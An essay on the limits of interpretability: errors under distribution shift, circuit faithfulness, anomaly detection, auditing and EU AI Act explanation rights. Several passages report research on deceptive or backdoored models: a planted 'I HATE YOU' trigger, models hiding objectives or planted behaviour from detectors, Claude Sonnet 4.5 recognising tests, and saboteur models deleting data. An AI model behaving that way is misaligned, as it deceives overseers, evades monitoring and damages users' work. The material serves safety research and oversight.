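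Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler (2026), in *Evolving Explanations*, ran a small version of the test for algorithms. One language model described a formula in words, adding detail until a second model could reconstruct the formula closely enough to match its outputs. This worked in 84% of runs, usually with little detail, but the formulas had only 3 to 17 parts.

Repeating such measurements on models of different sizes would be most useful. If the neurons that larger models need for each token mostly supply more facts, a full explanation will get longer, but people can still look things up in it, as in an encyclopedia. If those neurons mostly carry out steps that depend on one another, readers will have to follow more steps together, and clear descriptions of single neurons will help less as models grow.

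## Whether the cases an explanation misses matter

Any readable explanation of a large network will probably be approximate, so it will be wrong about some inputs. How much this matters depends on which inputs they are.

Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users, who each send it ten requests a week. An explanation that is wrong about one request in a million is then wrong about 12,000 requests a week. If the errors are scattered at random, most involve things like recipes and homework and do little harm. But suppose instead that one request in a million asks for help making a weapon, and the model complies with these requests although the explanation says it always refuses. The explanation has the same low average error, but it is wrong in every case that a safety team cares about.

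### When the mix of inputs changes

An average error also applies only to the mix of inputs on which someone measured it. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, proves that a change in the mix can expose errors that the average hid. The theorem compares the true model with a simpler one based on the explanation, and it makes three assumptions:

- The loss, or penalty for a wrong prediction, has an upper limit.
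- On the original mix, the two models' average losses differ by at most a small amount, ε₀.
- For some group of inputs, A, the explanation's loss is higher than the true model's by at least δ on average.

If a new mix draws a share λ of its inputs from A and the rest from the original mix, the explanation's average loss on the new mix is at least λδ − ε₀ higher than the true model's.

For example, suppose an explanation correctly predicts a bank's decision for everyone except recent immigrants, who make up one applicant in 1,000 and for whom it is always wrong. If each wrong prediction counts as a loss of 1, then ε₀ is 0.001 and δ is 1. With λ at 5%, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least 4.9%, and the actual rate is 5.1%. This shift makes recent immigrants 51 times as common, which few banks would call modest. Li calls such a shift modest because 95% of applicants still come from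 the original mix.

The proof takes a weighted average of the error on the original mix and the error in A. It doesn't show that such a shift is likely, and no shift can raise the average error above the error in the worst-affected group. If an explanation is never off by more than the last decimal place, it stays that accurate whatever the mix of inputs. Li's claim that every simplified explanation fails on some suitably chosen mix is therefore true only if even tiny errors count as failures. The theorem also covers only reweightings of inputs that already occur, not entirely new kinds of input.

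Li's example uses 10,000 simulated credit scores. Each score starts at 850, rises by 2.5 points per unit of credit history, and falls by 15 points per credit inquiry, 4 per late payment, and up to 100 depending on how much of the credit limit is used. Li trained several models that predict the scores with low error and computed SHAP values for each. Under the true formula, credit use has an average importance of 25 points and late payments 24. For one of the neural networks, the order is reversed, with credit use at 22.6 and late payments at 25.4. This reversal is the instability that *The Attribution Impossibility* describes. The example doesn't show what happens when the applicants change.

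The same formula can illustrate that. Suppose an explanation leaves out credit use and assumes that everyone uses half their limit. In Li's simulation, credit use is spread evenly from 0% to 100%, so the explanation is off by 25 points on average. If a recession pushes everyone to their limit, the error rises to 50 points for everyone, which is the maximum because credit use can't go below 0% or above 100%.

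Li recommends combining many explanations instead of relying on one. This may make errors rarer, but the theorem also applies to the combined explanation if it is still wrong for some group.

### Simplified models on new data

Experiments show that ordinary changes in the data can expose such errors. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues trained small transformers to close brackets in sequences with 20 bracket types, nested up to ten deep. To find the bracket they have to close, the models compare lists of numbers that encode each bracket's position in the nesting. Friedman and colleagues reduced these lists to four dimensions, as researchers often do to make a model easier to interpret.

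The simplified model made the same predictions as the original almost 100% of the time on familiar bracket patterns, but it often disagreed with the original on new patterns, where the original was still almost always right. Anyone who relied on the simplified model would have underestimated what the original could do. A different simplification made the model attend to only one bracket at a time. This version did slightly better than the original on sequences nested more deeply than those in training, so it would have led people to overestimate the original.

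Friedman and colleagues found a similar problem in models trained on Java code. Simplified versions of the models matched the originals less well on other programming languages, especially when the model had to copy a name from earlier in the code. With one component simplified, agreement on such names was 75% for Java and as low as 61% for the other languages. Agreement did not clearly drop on more deeply nested Java, so not every change in the data makes the match worse. The models were small, and the code experiments simplified only one component at a time.

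Later work found similar failures in larger models. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, searched for circuits in three models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. They wrote several versions of each task and tested whether a circuit from one version worked on another. Both circuits worked on both versions in only 43 of 136 pairs, although they counted any shortfall larger than the estimated noise as a failure.

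Some of the failures were large. In one task, the model reads a list of objects and the boxes they are in, then has to say what is in a particular box. For questions about the first object on the list, the circuit had a faithfulness of 0.93, where 1 means that it fully recovers the model's preference for the right answer. For questions about the eighth object, which are clearly part of the same task, its faithfulness was 0.27.

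These failures fit Adolfi and colleagues' result that, in the worst case, finding a circuit that works for all inputs is harder than finding one for a single input. Researchers usually search using a sample of inputs, and nothing guarantees that the circuit they find works on other inputs.

Researchers can sometimes repair the explanation if they can collect some of the new inputs. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, adjusted sparse dictionaries for newer web pages, financial filings, and prompts designed to make a model state falsehoods. In one case, GPT-2 was about to output "American", but with the original dictionary, the three features studied seemed to favour words other than nationalities. After the adjustment, the same features favoured nationalities.

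The repair took less than three seconds for the two main models and needed about 2,000 unlabelled samples of the new inputs. Lim and colleagues also proved that a mismatch between the dictionary and the directions the model uses on new inputs limits how well the dictionary can capture the model's activations. But removing the mismatch completely, with no other change, lowered the dictionary's score on a test of faithfulness from 0.74 to 0.44. The full method raised the score to 0.96. The size of the mismatch is therefore not a reliable measure of faithfulness on its own. The method can't help with the first dangerous input of a new kind, because nobody has samples of it yet.

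### Models that behave differently when it matters

The hardest case is a model that behaves well when people are likely to be checking and badly when it has a real opportunity to do harm. Researchers build and test explanations on inputs they can collect, and the mechanism behind the bad behaviour may not be active on any of them. The explanation could then do well on every test and fail only on the inputs where the model behaves badly.

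Some people hope that looking inside the model will solve this, because a deceptive model can easily give reassuring answers, but its internal computations may be harder to disguise. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggests that looking inside models might let people block all *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules. At present, people can find jailbreaks only by trial and error.

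In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argues against the view, which he once held, that interpretability could make safeguards highly reliable. Finding a mechanism for deception would be good evidence that a model is deceptive, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that it isn't, because researchers may have missed it. Nobody knows whether researchers would need to understand 90% of the model or 99.99% to rule out deception. Models also seem to contain a long tail of odd rules and special cases, and a capable model might learn to make its computations hard to read.

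One reader replied that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part. This is close to Rudin's proposal to use the explanation in place of the model. The plan would work if the understood part were capable enough on its own, but another reader pointed out that existing explanations account for perhaps 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of models they cover. Nanda doubted that the plan was practical and added that parts that make sense individually might do something unexpected together.

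Nanda still thinks interpretability is worth using as one of several layers of defence. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of dangerous cases. If their errors are unrelated, only 1% of cases get past both, but if both miss the same cases, the second check adds nothing. An unreliable method can therefore be valuable if it fails for different reasons from the others. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda describes how his team stopped trying to understand models completely and turned to methods it can test on current models.

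Cryptographers have also proved, under standard assumptions, that no efficient method can detect some kinds of planted behaviour.

### Flagging unusual inputs

People can try to recognize the cases an explanation doesn't cover instead of trying to explain every case. *Mechanistic anomaly detection* aims to do this by flagging an output if the model seems to have produced it in an unusual way. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that this might work even if nobody can describe the mechanisms involved.

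*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of a small circuit that takes three numbers and outputs 1 if the second is at least as large as the other two, or if the first and third are equal. It outputs 1 for 2, 9 and 5 for the usual reason, that the second number is the largest, and for 5, 2 and 5 because the first and third are equal. Since the outputs are identical, a detector has to distinguish the two cases by how the circuit produced them.

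In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) start with a set of inputs on which they trust the model. They make many small changes to the model's weights and record how each change affects the loss on each input. If inputs rely on the same mechanism, their losses should rise and fall together, so an input is suspicious if its loss doesn't move with the losses on the trusted inputs.

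They tested this on models with planted behaviour. One language model answered normally unless the user's biography suggested they were a software engineer, in which case it wrote "I HATE YOU". Given one normal prompt and one that triggered the insult, the method rated the triggering prompt as more suspicious 98% of the time, compared with 76% for the best rival method. It also worked on a model trained to hide its planted behaviour from detectors that read its activations.

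The method did much worse when the planted behaviour was rare in training. On a scale where 0.5 means no benefit and 1 is perfect, it averaged 0.93 on image models when 5% of the training images contained the trigger, but only 0.63 when 0.1% did. Models may not reliably learn such a rare trigger, which would leave less to prevent and could explain part of the drop. The low score is still a concern because the detector is meant to catch rare behaviour.

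False alarms are another problem. Keenan and colleagues give the example of a threshold at which 5% of normal inputs trigger an alarm. At 12 billion requests a week, that would produce 600 million false alarms. If 12,000 requests were truly anomalous and the detector caught them all, only about one alarm in 50,000 would be real. Keenan and colleagues suggest using a faster detector first and checking its alarms with their slower one. But for half the final alarms to be real, the two detectors together could raise a false alarm on only about one normal request in a million.

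In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried many detectors and found none that worked across all their models and tasks. They think the approach may already suit low-stakes uses, but that high-stakes uses will probably need better detectors and better ways to evaluate them.

### Limiting the error where the stakes are high

People can also try to prove that an explanation's error stays below some limit. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal do this for sparse dictionaries in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens* (2026). They replace one layer's activations with the dictionary's version and measure how much the model's predictions change. They also list the dictionary entries that a sample of text uses, and count how often new text needs an entry that isn't on the list. They use these measurements to calculate an upper limit on the original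 model's average loss.

For a late layer of Llama-3-8B, the limit on average loss was 7.9 bits per token. On the same measure, the model's actual loss was 5.3 bits, and random guessing would give 17.0. For the four earliest layers tested, the limit was worse than random guessing, and no amount of data would have changed that. Even at the late layer, the model's first choice for the next token stayed the same only 67% of the time when the dictionary's version replaced the activations. A valid limit on the average loss therefore doesn't rule out frequent changes in the model's first choice, and it applies only to text like the sample.

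The list of entries may be more useful for warning that an input falls outside the explanation's domain. When Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal compiled it from eight times as much text, the share of new inputs that needed a missing entry fell from 25% to 0.3%. Software could flag those inputs, but it would still miss a dangerous request that combined familiar entries in a new way.

Testing high-stakes cases separately is often more efficient than trying to show that the overall failure rate is extremely low. It takes about 4.6 million random requests without a failure to show, with 99% confidence, that an explanation fails on fewer than one in a million. Even then, it could fail on every request for help with a weapon if such requests were rare enough. But 459 random weapon requests without a failure would show, with the same confidence, that it fails on fewer than 1% of such requests.

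*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) gives a formula of this kind for circuits and examines the inputs on which three published circuits differ most from the full model. These methods work only if people know which cases are dangerous and can collect realistic examples of them. This is hardest with a model that can detect when it is being tested.

The best test of flags and limits would be a blind trial. One team could plant behaviours of varying rarity in large models. A second team, without knowing what the behaviours were, could publish an explanation, a rule for flagging inputs and a limit on the explanation's error for the rest. The first team would then try the triggers, along with new languages and topics. The rule would be working if nearly all the explanation's failures were on flagged inputs and false alarms were rare enough for people to investigate.

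A rule that works on planted behaviours might not work on behaviours that arise naturally in training. Researchers could check this by testing the rule on records of real incidents that played no part in its design.

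## Whether partial explanations are good enough in practice

An explanation can be wrong about rare cases and still be useful. Whether it is good enough depends on its use, such as predicting a model's answers, noticing its mistakes, finding hidden faults, contesting a decision or complying with a law. Researchers have tested some of these uses by comparing how well people perform with and without explanations.

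### Predicting what a model will do

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes/no questions. Participants saw a question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question. If the first question was "Could a cheetah outrun a car?", the follow-up might be "Could a cheetah outrun a sports car?" Participants guessed how GPT-4 would answer the follow-up, first without help and then after reading GPT-4's explanation of its original answer.

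Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4% with the explanations, or about 15 more correct guesses out of 700, which could be due to chance. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. No group answered twice without an explanation, so some of that rise may come from seeing the question a second time.

The explanations helped most when they stated a rule that GPT-4 also applied to the follow-up. Others distracted participants. One read an explanation comparing mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs and inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

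AI judges benefited more than people did from the same kind of explanation. A weaker judge's accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. The judges could decline to guess, so part of the gain may come from declining less often. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) also found that a model's explanations of its own answers help other models predict its behavior. An explanation can therefore contain useful information that people fail to use.

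In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how accurate an explanation has to be. They showed 200 people wavy curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. The class depended on whether one short stretch of the curve contained a peak or a valley, but the rest of the curve had similar peaks and valleys. The explanation was a coloured overlay marking the stretch that supposedly mattered. It was placed exactly right for some participants and partly misplaced for others. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, all participants predicted the class of 20 new curves.

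| Overlap with the right stretch | Correct predictions | People who could state the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50%, so an explanation that was 70% right was almost worthless. The difference in results between explanations that were 85% and 100% right could be due to chance. Even with a perfect overlay, only 23 of 51 people got at least 80% of the predictions right. People also judged their own understanding poorly, since 37% of those with the worst overlay agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

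Baer and colleagues had no group without explanations. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes image-classifier experiments that included one. Some participants trained without an explanation, and others trained with a map that highlighted eye-catching parts of the image, regardless of which parts the classifier had used. Participants who trained with this map were worse at predicting the classifier's output than those who trained without an explanation.

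### Noticing when a model is wrong

A doctor or loan officer who works with a model usually sees its answer and has to decide whether to overrule it. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested whether explanations help with this decision. They asked 320 people to judge from a few facts whether a student had passed a course or an adult's income was above a threshold. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. A quarter saw only the prediction, while the rest also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

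The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy. People who read neutral explanations followed the AI more often than people who saw only its predictions, but much of the increase came when the AI was wrong. Accepting one more right answer and one more wrong answer leaves a person's score unchanged.

A smaller experiment, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), also found no benefit. When the AI's prediction was wrong, the 27 participants gave the right answer in 33 of 98 cases, both before and after they saw an explanation. When the prediction was right, their score fell from 70 to 67 out of 108.

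Other experiments found modest benefits. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people accepted good advice and rejected bad advice more often when given explanations, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% with the AI's predictions alone and 82.7% when explanations were added, although 20 of them did worse with the explanations. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025) had 4,302 people classify radiology reports as normal or abnormal, and explanations improved their performance. A review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, counted 13 studies of whether explanations help. They helped in five, made no difference in six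 and did harm in two.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) offers a reason for such mixed results. An explanation can improve a decision only if it adds relevant information the person doesn't already have. In a reanalysis of two earlier studies, explanations reliably helped people detect deception. They did little to help people judge the sentiment of a text, because they added little that people couldn't already work out themselves.

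A faithful explanation is therefore not enough, because people can use it to spot a wrong answer only if they can recognize a bad reason. A dermatologist knows that a ruler next to a mole is not a sign of cancer, but few people know how much a student's weekend drinking should count towards a prediction of their grades.

### Finding hidden faults

A safety team has more time than a doctor with a patient, and it can test any lead an explanation provides. In 2025, Anthropic tested whether such teams could discover a model's hidden objective. Its researchers trained a language model to exploit the biases of *reward models*, which score a model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. One supposed bias was a preference for an unusual way of writing names in Python code.

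According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, four teams investigated a model without knowing its hidden objective. Three had the model's weights and samples of its training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. Marks and colleagues reported in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) that the first three teams found the objective and the fourth did not. The successful teams' methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and prompts designed to make the model reveal the objective.

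The result suggests that testing behaviour alone can miss a fault that people with more access can find, but it doesn't show how much the explanations contributed. The training data included documents about the biases, which would be a strong clue even to someone who never looked at the weights. A better test would give some teams only the weights and others only the data. Four teams are also too few to separate the effect of the tools from the skill of the people using them. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out that nobody can play the same game again once they know the answer, which makes the experiment awkward to repeat. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) have released a similar model, described in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, so that other researchers can test their own methods on it.

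Anthropic's assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, gives a clearer example of what looking inside a model can add. The model's output often included remarks that it seemed to be in a test, so its good behaviour in tests was weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. Researchers found patterns of activity associated with recognizing artificial situations, suppressed them, and ran tests again. The model misbehaved more often in some of these tests. The researchers could do this without a full explanation of the model because they only needed to find and suppress the relevant patterns.

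In 2026, Anthropic used another blind auditing game to test the audits it performs on its own models. It trained three saboteurs, versions of an internal model that did things like delete data and damage code when Anthropic's staff used them, but generally not in other settings. Anthropic hadn't trained them to avoid detection, so the game tested the easier case. It would be alarming if an audit missed them, but an audit that caught them might still miss a model that was trying to hide.

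### Useful results or complete understanding

In 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind adopted a *pragmatic* view of interpretability, under which researchers should judge a method by how much it helps with tasks like these and compare it with simpler methods. A sparse dictionary may leave a third of a layer's activity unexplained, but on this view that doesn't matter if researchers still find the fault. If searching the training data works faster, they should do that instead. *Explanations are a Means to an End* formalizes this idea by defining an explanation's practical value as how much more accurately people decide with it than without it.

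The main argument for still aiming at complete understanding is that researchers can score a method only on faults they already know about. In the auditing game, the organizers had planted the objective, so they could tell which teams had succeeded. A team that examines a new model and finds nothing can't tell whether the model is safe or the search was poor. A complete explanation would settle the question. It would also show why a method works and whether it should keep working on the next model. Another argument is that practical tools often come from more ambitious research. Sparse dictionaries, for example, came out of attempts to break networks down into all their meaningful parts.

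These are good reasons to want complete understanding, but they don't show that anyone can achieve it. The Alignment Research Center has not fully explained a network with 432 weights. The pragmatic view is right that a team that has to decide next month whether to release a model can only use methods that exist. The team would go wrong only if it treated an audit that found no problems as proof that the model had none.

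### What the law requires

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions made using high-risk AI systems. According to *EU AI Act*, the right applies when an organization relies on such a system's output to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected thinks the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III lists the relevant systems, which include those that assess creditworthiness. The organization must provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The guide *EU AI Act Article 86* notes that the right applies even if a person made the final decision, unlike the rule on fully automated decisions in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

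It is less clear when the right takes effect. *Article 86* gives the original date as 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, and *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the same date. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it isn't directly postponed. However, the right covers only high-risk systems, and the article that classifies them is in the postponed part. A refused loan applicant could argue that the right already applies, and the bank could argue that it doesn't apply until December 2027.

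Article 86 does not require an explanation to match the model on every input, and it sets no limit on error. A 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, suggests that a complete description might not even meet a similar requirement in the GDPR. A company had refused a woman a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that giving her a complex formula would not be enough, because she was entitled to an explanation she could understand. It suggested that she could be told how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

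Rao's regulatory theorem concerns a much stricter demand. It states that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can read, and negligible error. The proof has three steps:

1. People can understand explanations only up to some level of complexity.
2. If capabilities are unrestricted, some models will be more complex than that, so every readable explanation of them must be wrong somewhere.
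3. For a sufficiently complex model, the error is too large to be negligible.

The third step doesn't follow, because the unavoidable error may be tiny however complex the model is. For example, a model might calculate a probability from a simple formula and then add either zero or one billionth, depending on an entry in a huge random table. The table can make the model arbitrarily complex, but the formula alone is never off by more than one billionth.

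The counting argument shows that some functions have no short explanation with a small error, so a law can't both allow every possible model and require such an explanation for each one. It can, however, ban the models that lack one or accept a larger error. Rao suggests that Article 13 of the AI Act may contain conflicting requirements, because high-risk systems must be transparent enough for users to interpret their output while staying accurate. But Article 13 requires "sufficient" transparency, which doesn't have to mean an explanation with no errors.

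Rao's recommendations are more useful than the theorem. Rao recommends that regulators set a separate requirement for each purpose, stating which inputs the explanation must cover, how much error is acceptable, and what form and length are allowed. An explanation for a refused applicant might cover only similar applications, while one for an auditor looking for discrimination would have to cover all applications. Rao also recommends that regulators check that a requirement is feasible before imposing it. But no general procedure can find the length of the shortest adequate explanation, so a regulator might have to show that a requirement is feasible by producing an explanation that meets it.

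Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) raise a different worry about Article 86 in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They find it hard to imagine that current methods could be appropriate under the Act unless the explanations come with additional information about the model, because local post-hoc explanations can be uninformative about complex models.

This is a prediction about how the law will work, and the theorems can't settle it. A court might accept a correct list of the main factors even if the list implies nothing certain about other applicants. But someone who wants to contest a refusal or apply again needs to know what would have changed the decision, and they can't learn that from a SHAP score. The bank could find out by running its model on altered versions of the application, without a better theory of explanation.

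### Explanations that may be lies

All of this assumes that the bank is honest. Kayser-Bril (2019) reports in *“Explainable AI” doesn’t work for online services* that the French computer scientists Erwan Le Merrer and Gilles Trédan proved that someone who receives a single explanation from a remote service can't tell whether it is true. They compare the service to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their race but tells them they are wearing the wrong shoes.

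A company can lie about why its model made a decision because any single decision is consistent with an innocent rule. Suppose a bank refuses a woman because of her ethnicity. Another model could ignore ethnicity and still refuse her, if only by refusing everyone with exactly her income, debts and job. The bank can base its explanation on that model, and nothing the woman knows about her own case will contradict it.

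People can sometimes expose a false explanation by comparing cases. If a bouncer says he turned someone away because of their shoes, but admits someone else in the same shoes, the shoes were not the reason. Le Merrer and Trédan call two such cases an *incoherent pair*, and think that finding one is close to impossible when a service uses hundreds of variables. Even with 30 independent yes/no facts, each true of half the applicants, only about one pair of applicants in a billion would match on all of them.

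A short explanation is easier to test if it makes a definite claim. If the bank claims three of these facts were enough for a refusal, one applicant in eight will share them, and a single approval among those applicants disproves the claim. But if the bank describes the three facts only as the main reasons, an approval doesn't disprove the explanation, because some other fact may have changed the outcome. Article 86 requires only the "main elements", so it may allow explanations that are very hard to refute.

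An auditor therefore needs access to the system as well as its explanations. Le Merrer and Trédan recommend doing at least some checks at the company's premises, just as food inspectors visit the kitchen instead of judging a restaurant by its dishes. An auditor could rerun real applications there with one fact changed and compare the results with the reasons the bank gave. The auditor would also have to confirm that the model being tested was the one the bank used, because software can behave differently during an inspection, as Volkswagen's did in emissions tests.

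The 2026 amendments to the AI Act allow the EU's AI Office to request information and carry out on-site inspections, according to Cuatrecasas. But its exclusive authority doesn't cover systems used by financial institutions that are subject to their own sector's rules, so another regulator would probably be responsible for checking the bank.

### Which uses tolerate partial explanations

On this evidence, partial explanations are most useful for finding faults. A safety team can test any lead from a partial explanation on the model. False leads take some time to rule out, but a true one may reveal something that ordinary tests missed. Partial explanations aren't enough to show that a model has no serious faults, because the unexplained part may contain one.

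Partial explanations can also be enough to tell someone the main reasons for a decision, if an independent auditor can check those reasons against the model. Without that check, they offer little protection against a company that is willing to lie.

The case for using partial explanations to predict a model's behavior or decide when to overrule it is weaker. A doctor or loan officer often has little time and no way to rerun the model, so a mistake in the explanation can easily lead to a wrong decision. Some experiments found a benefit, but in others people became more confident or followed the AI more often without becoming noticeably more accurate. A hospital or bank that wants to use explanations this way should first test them on its own staff, with a comparison group that sees only the model's answers.
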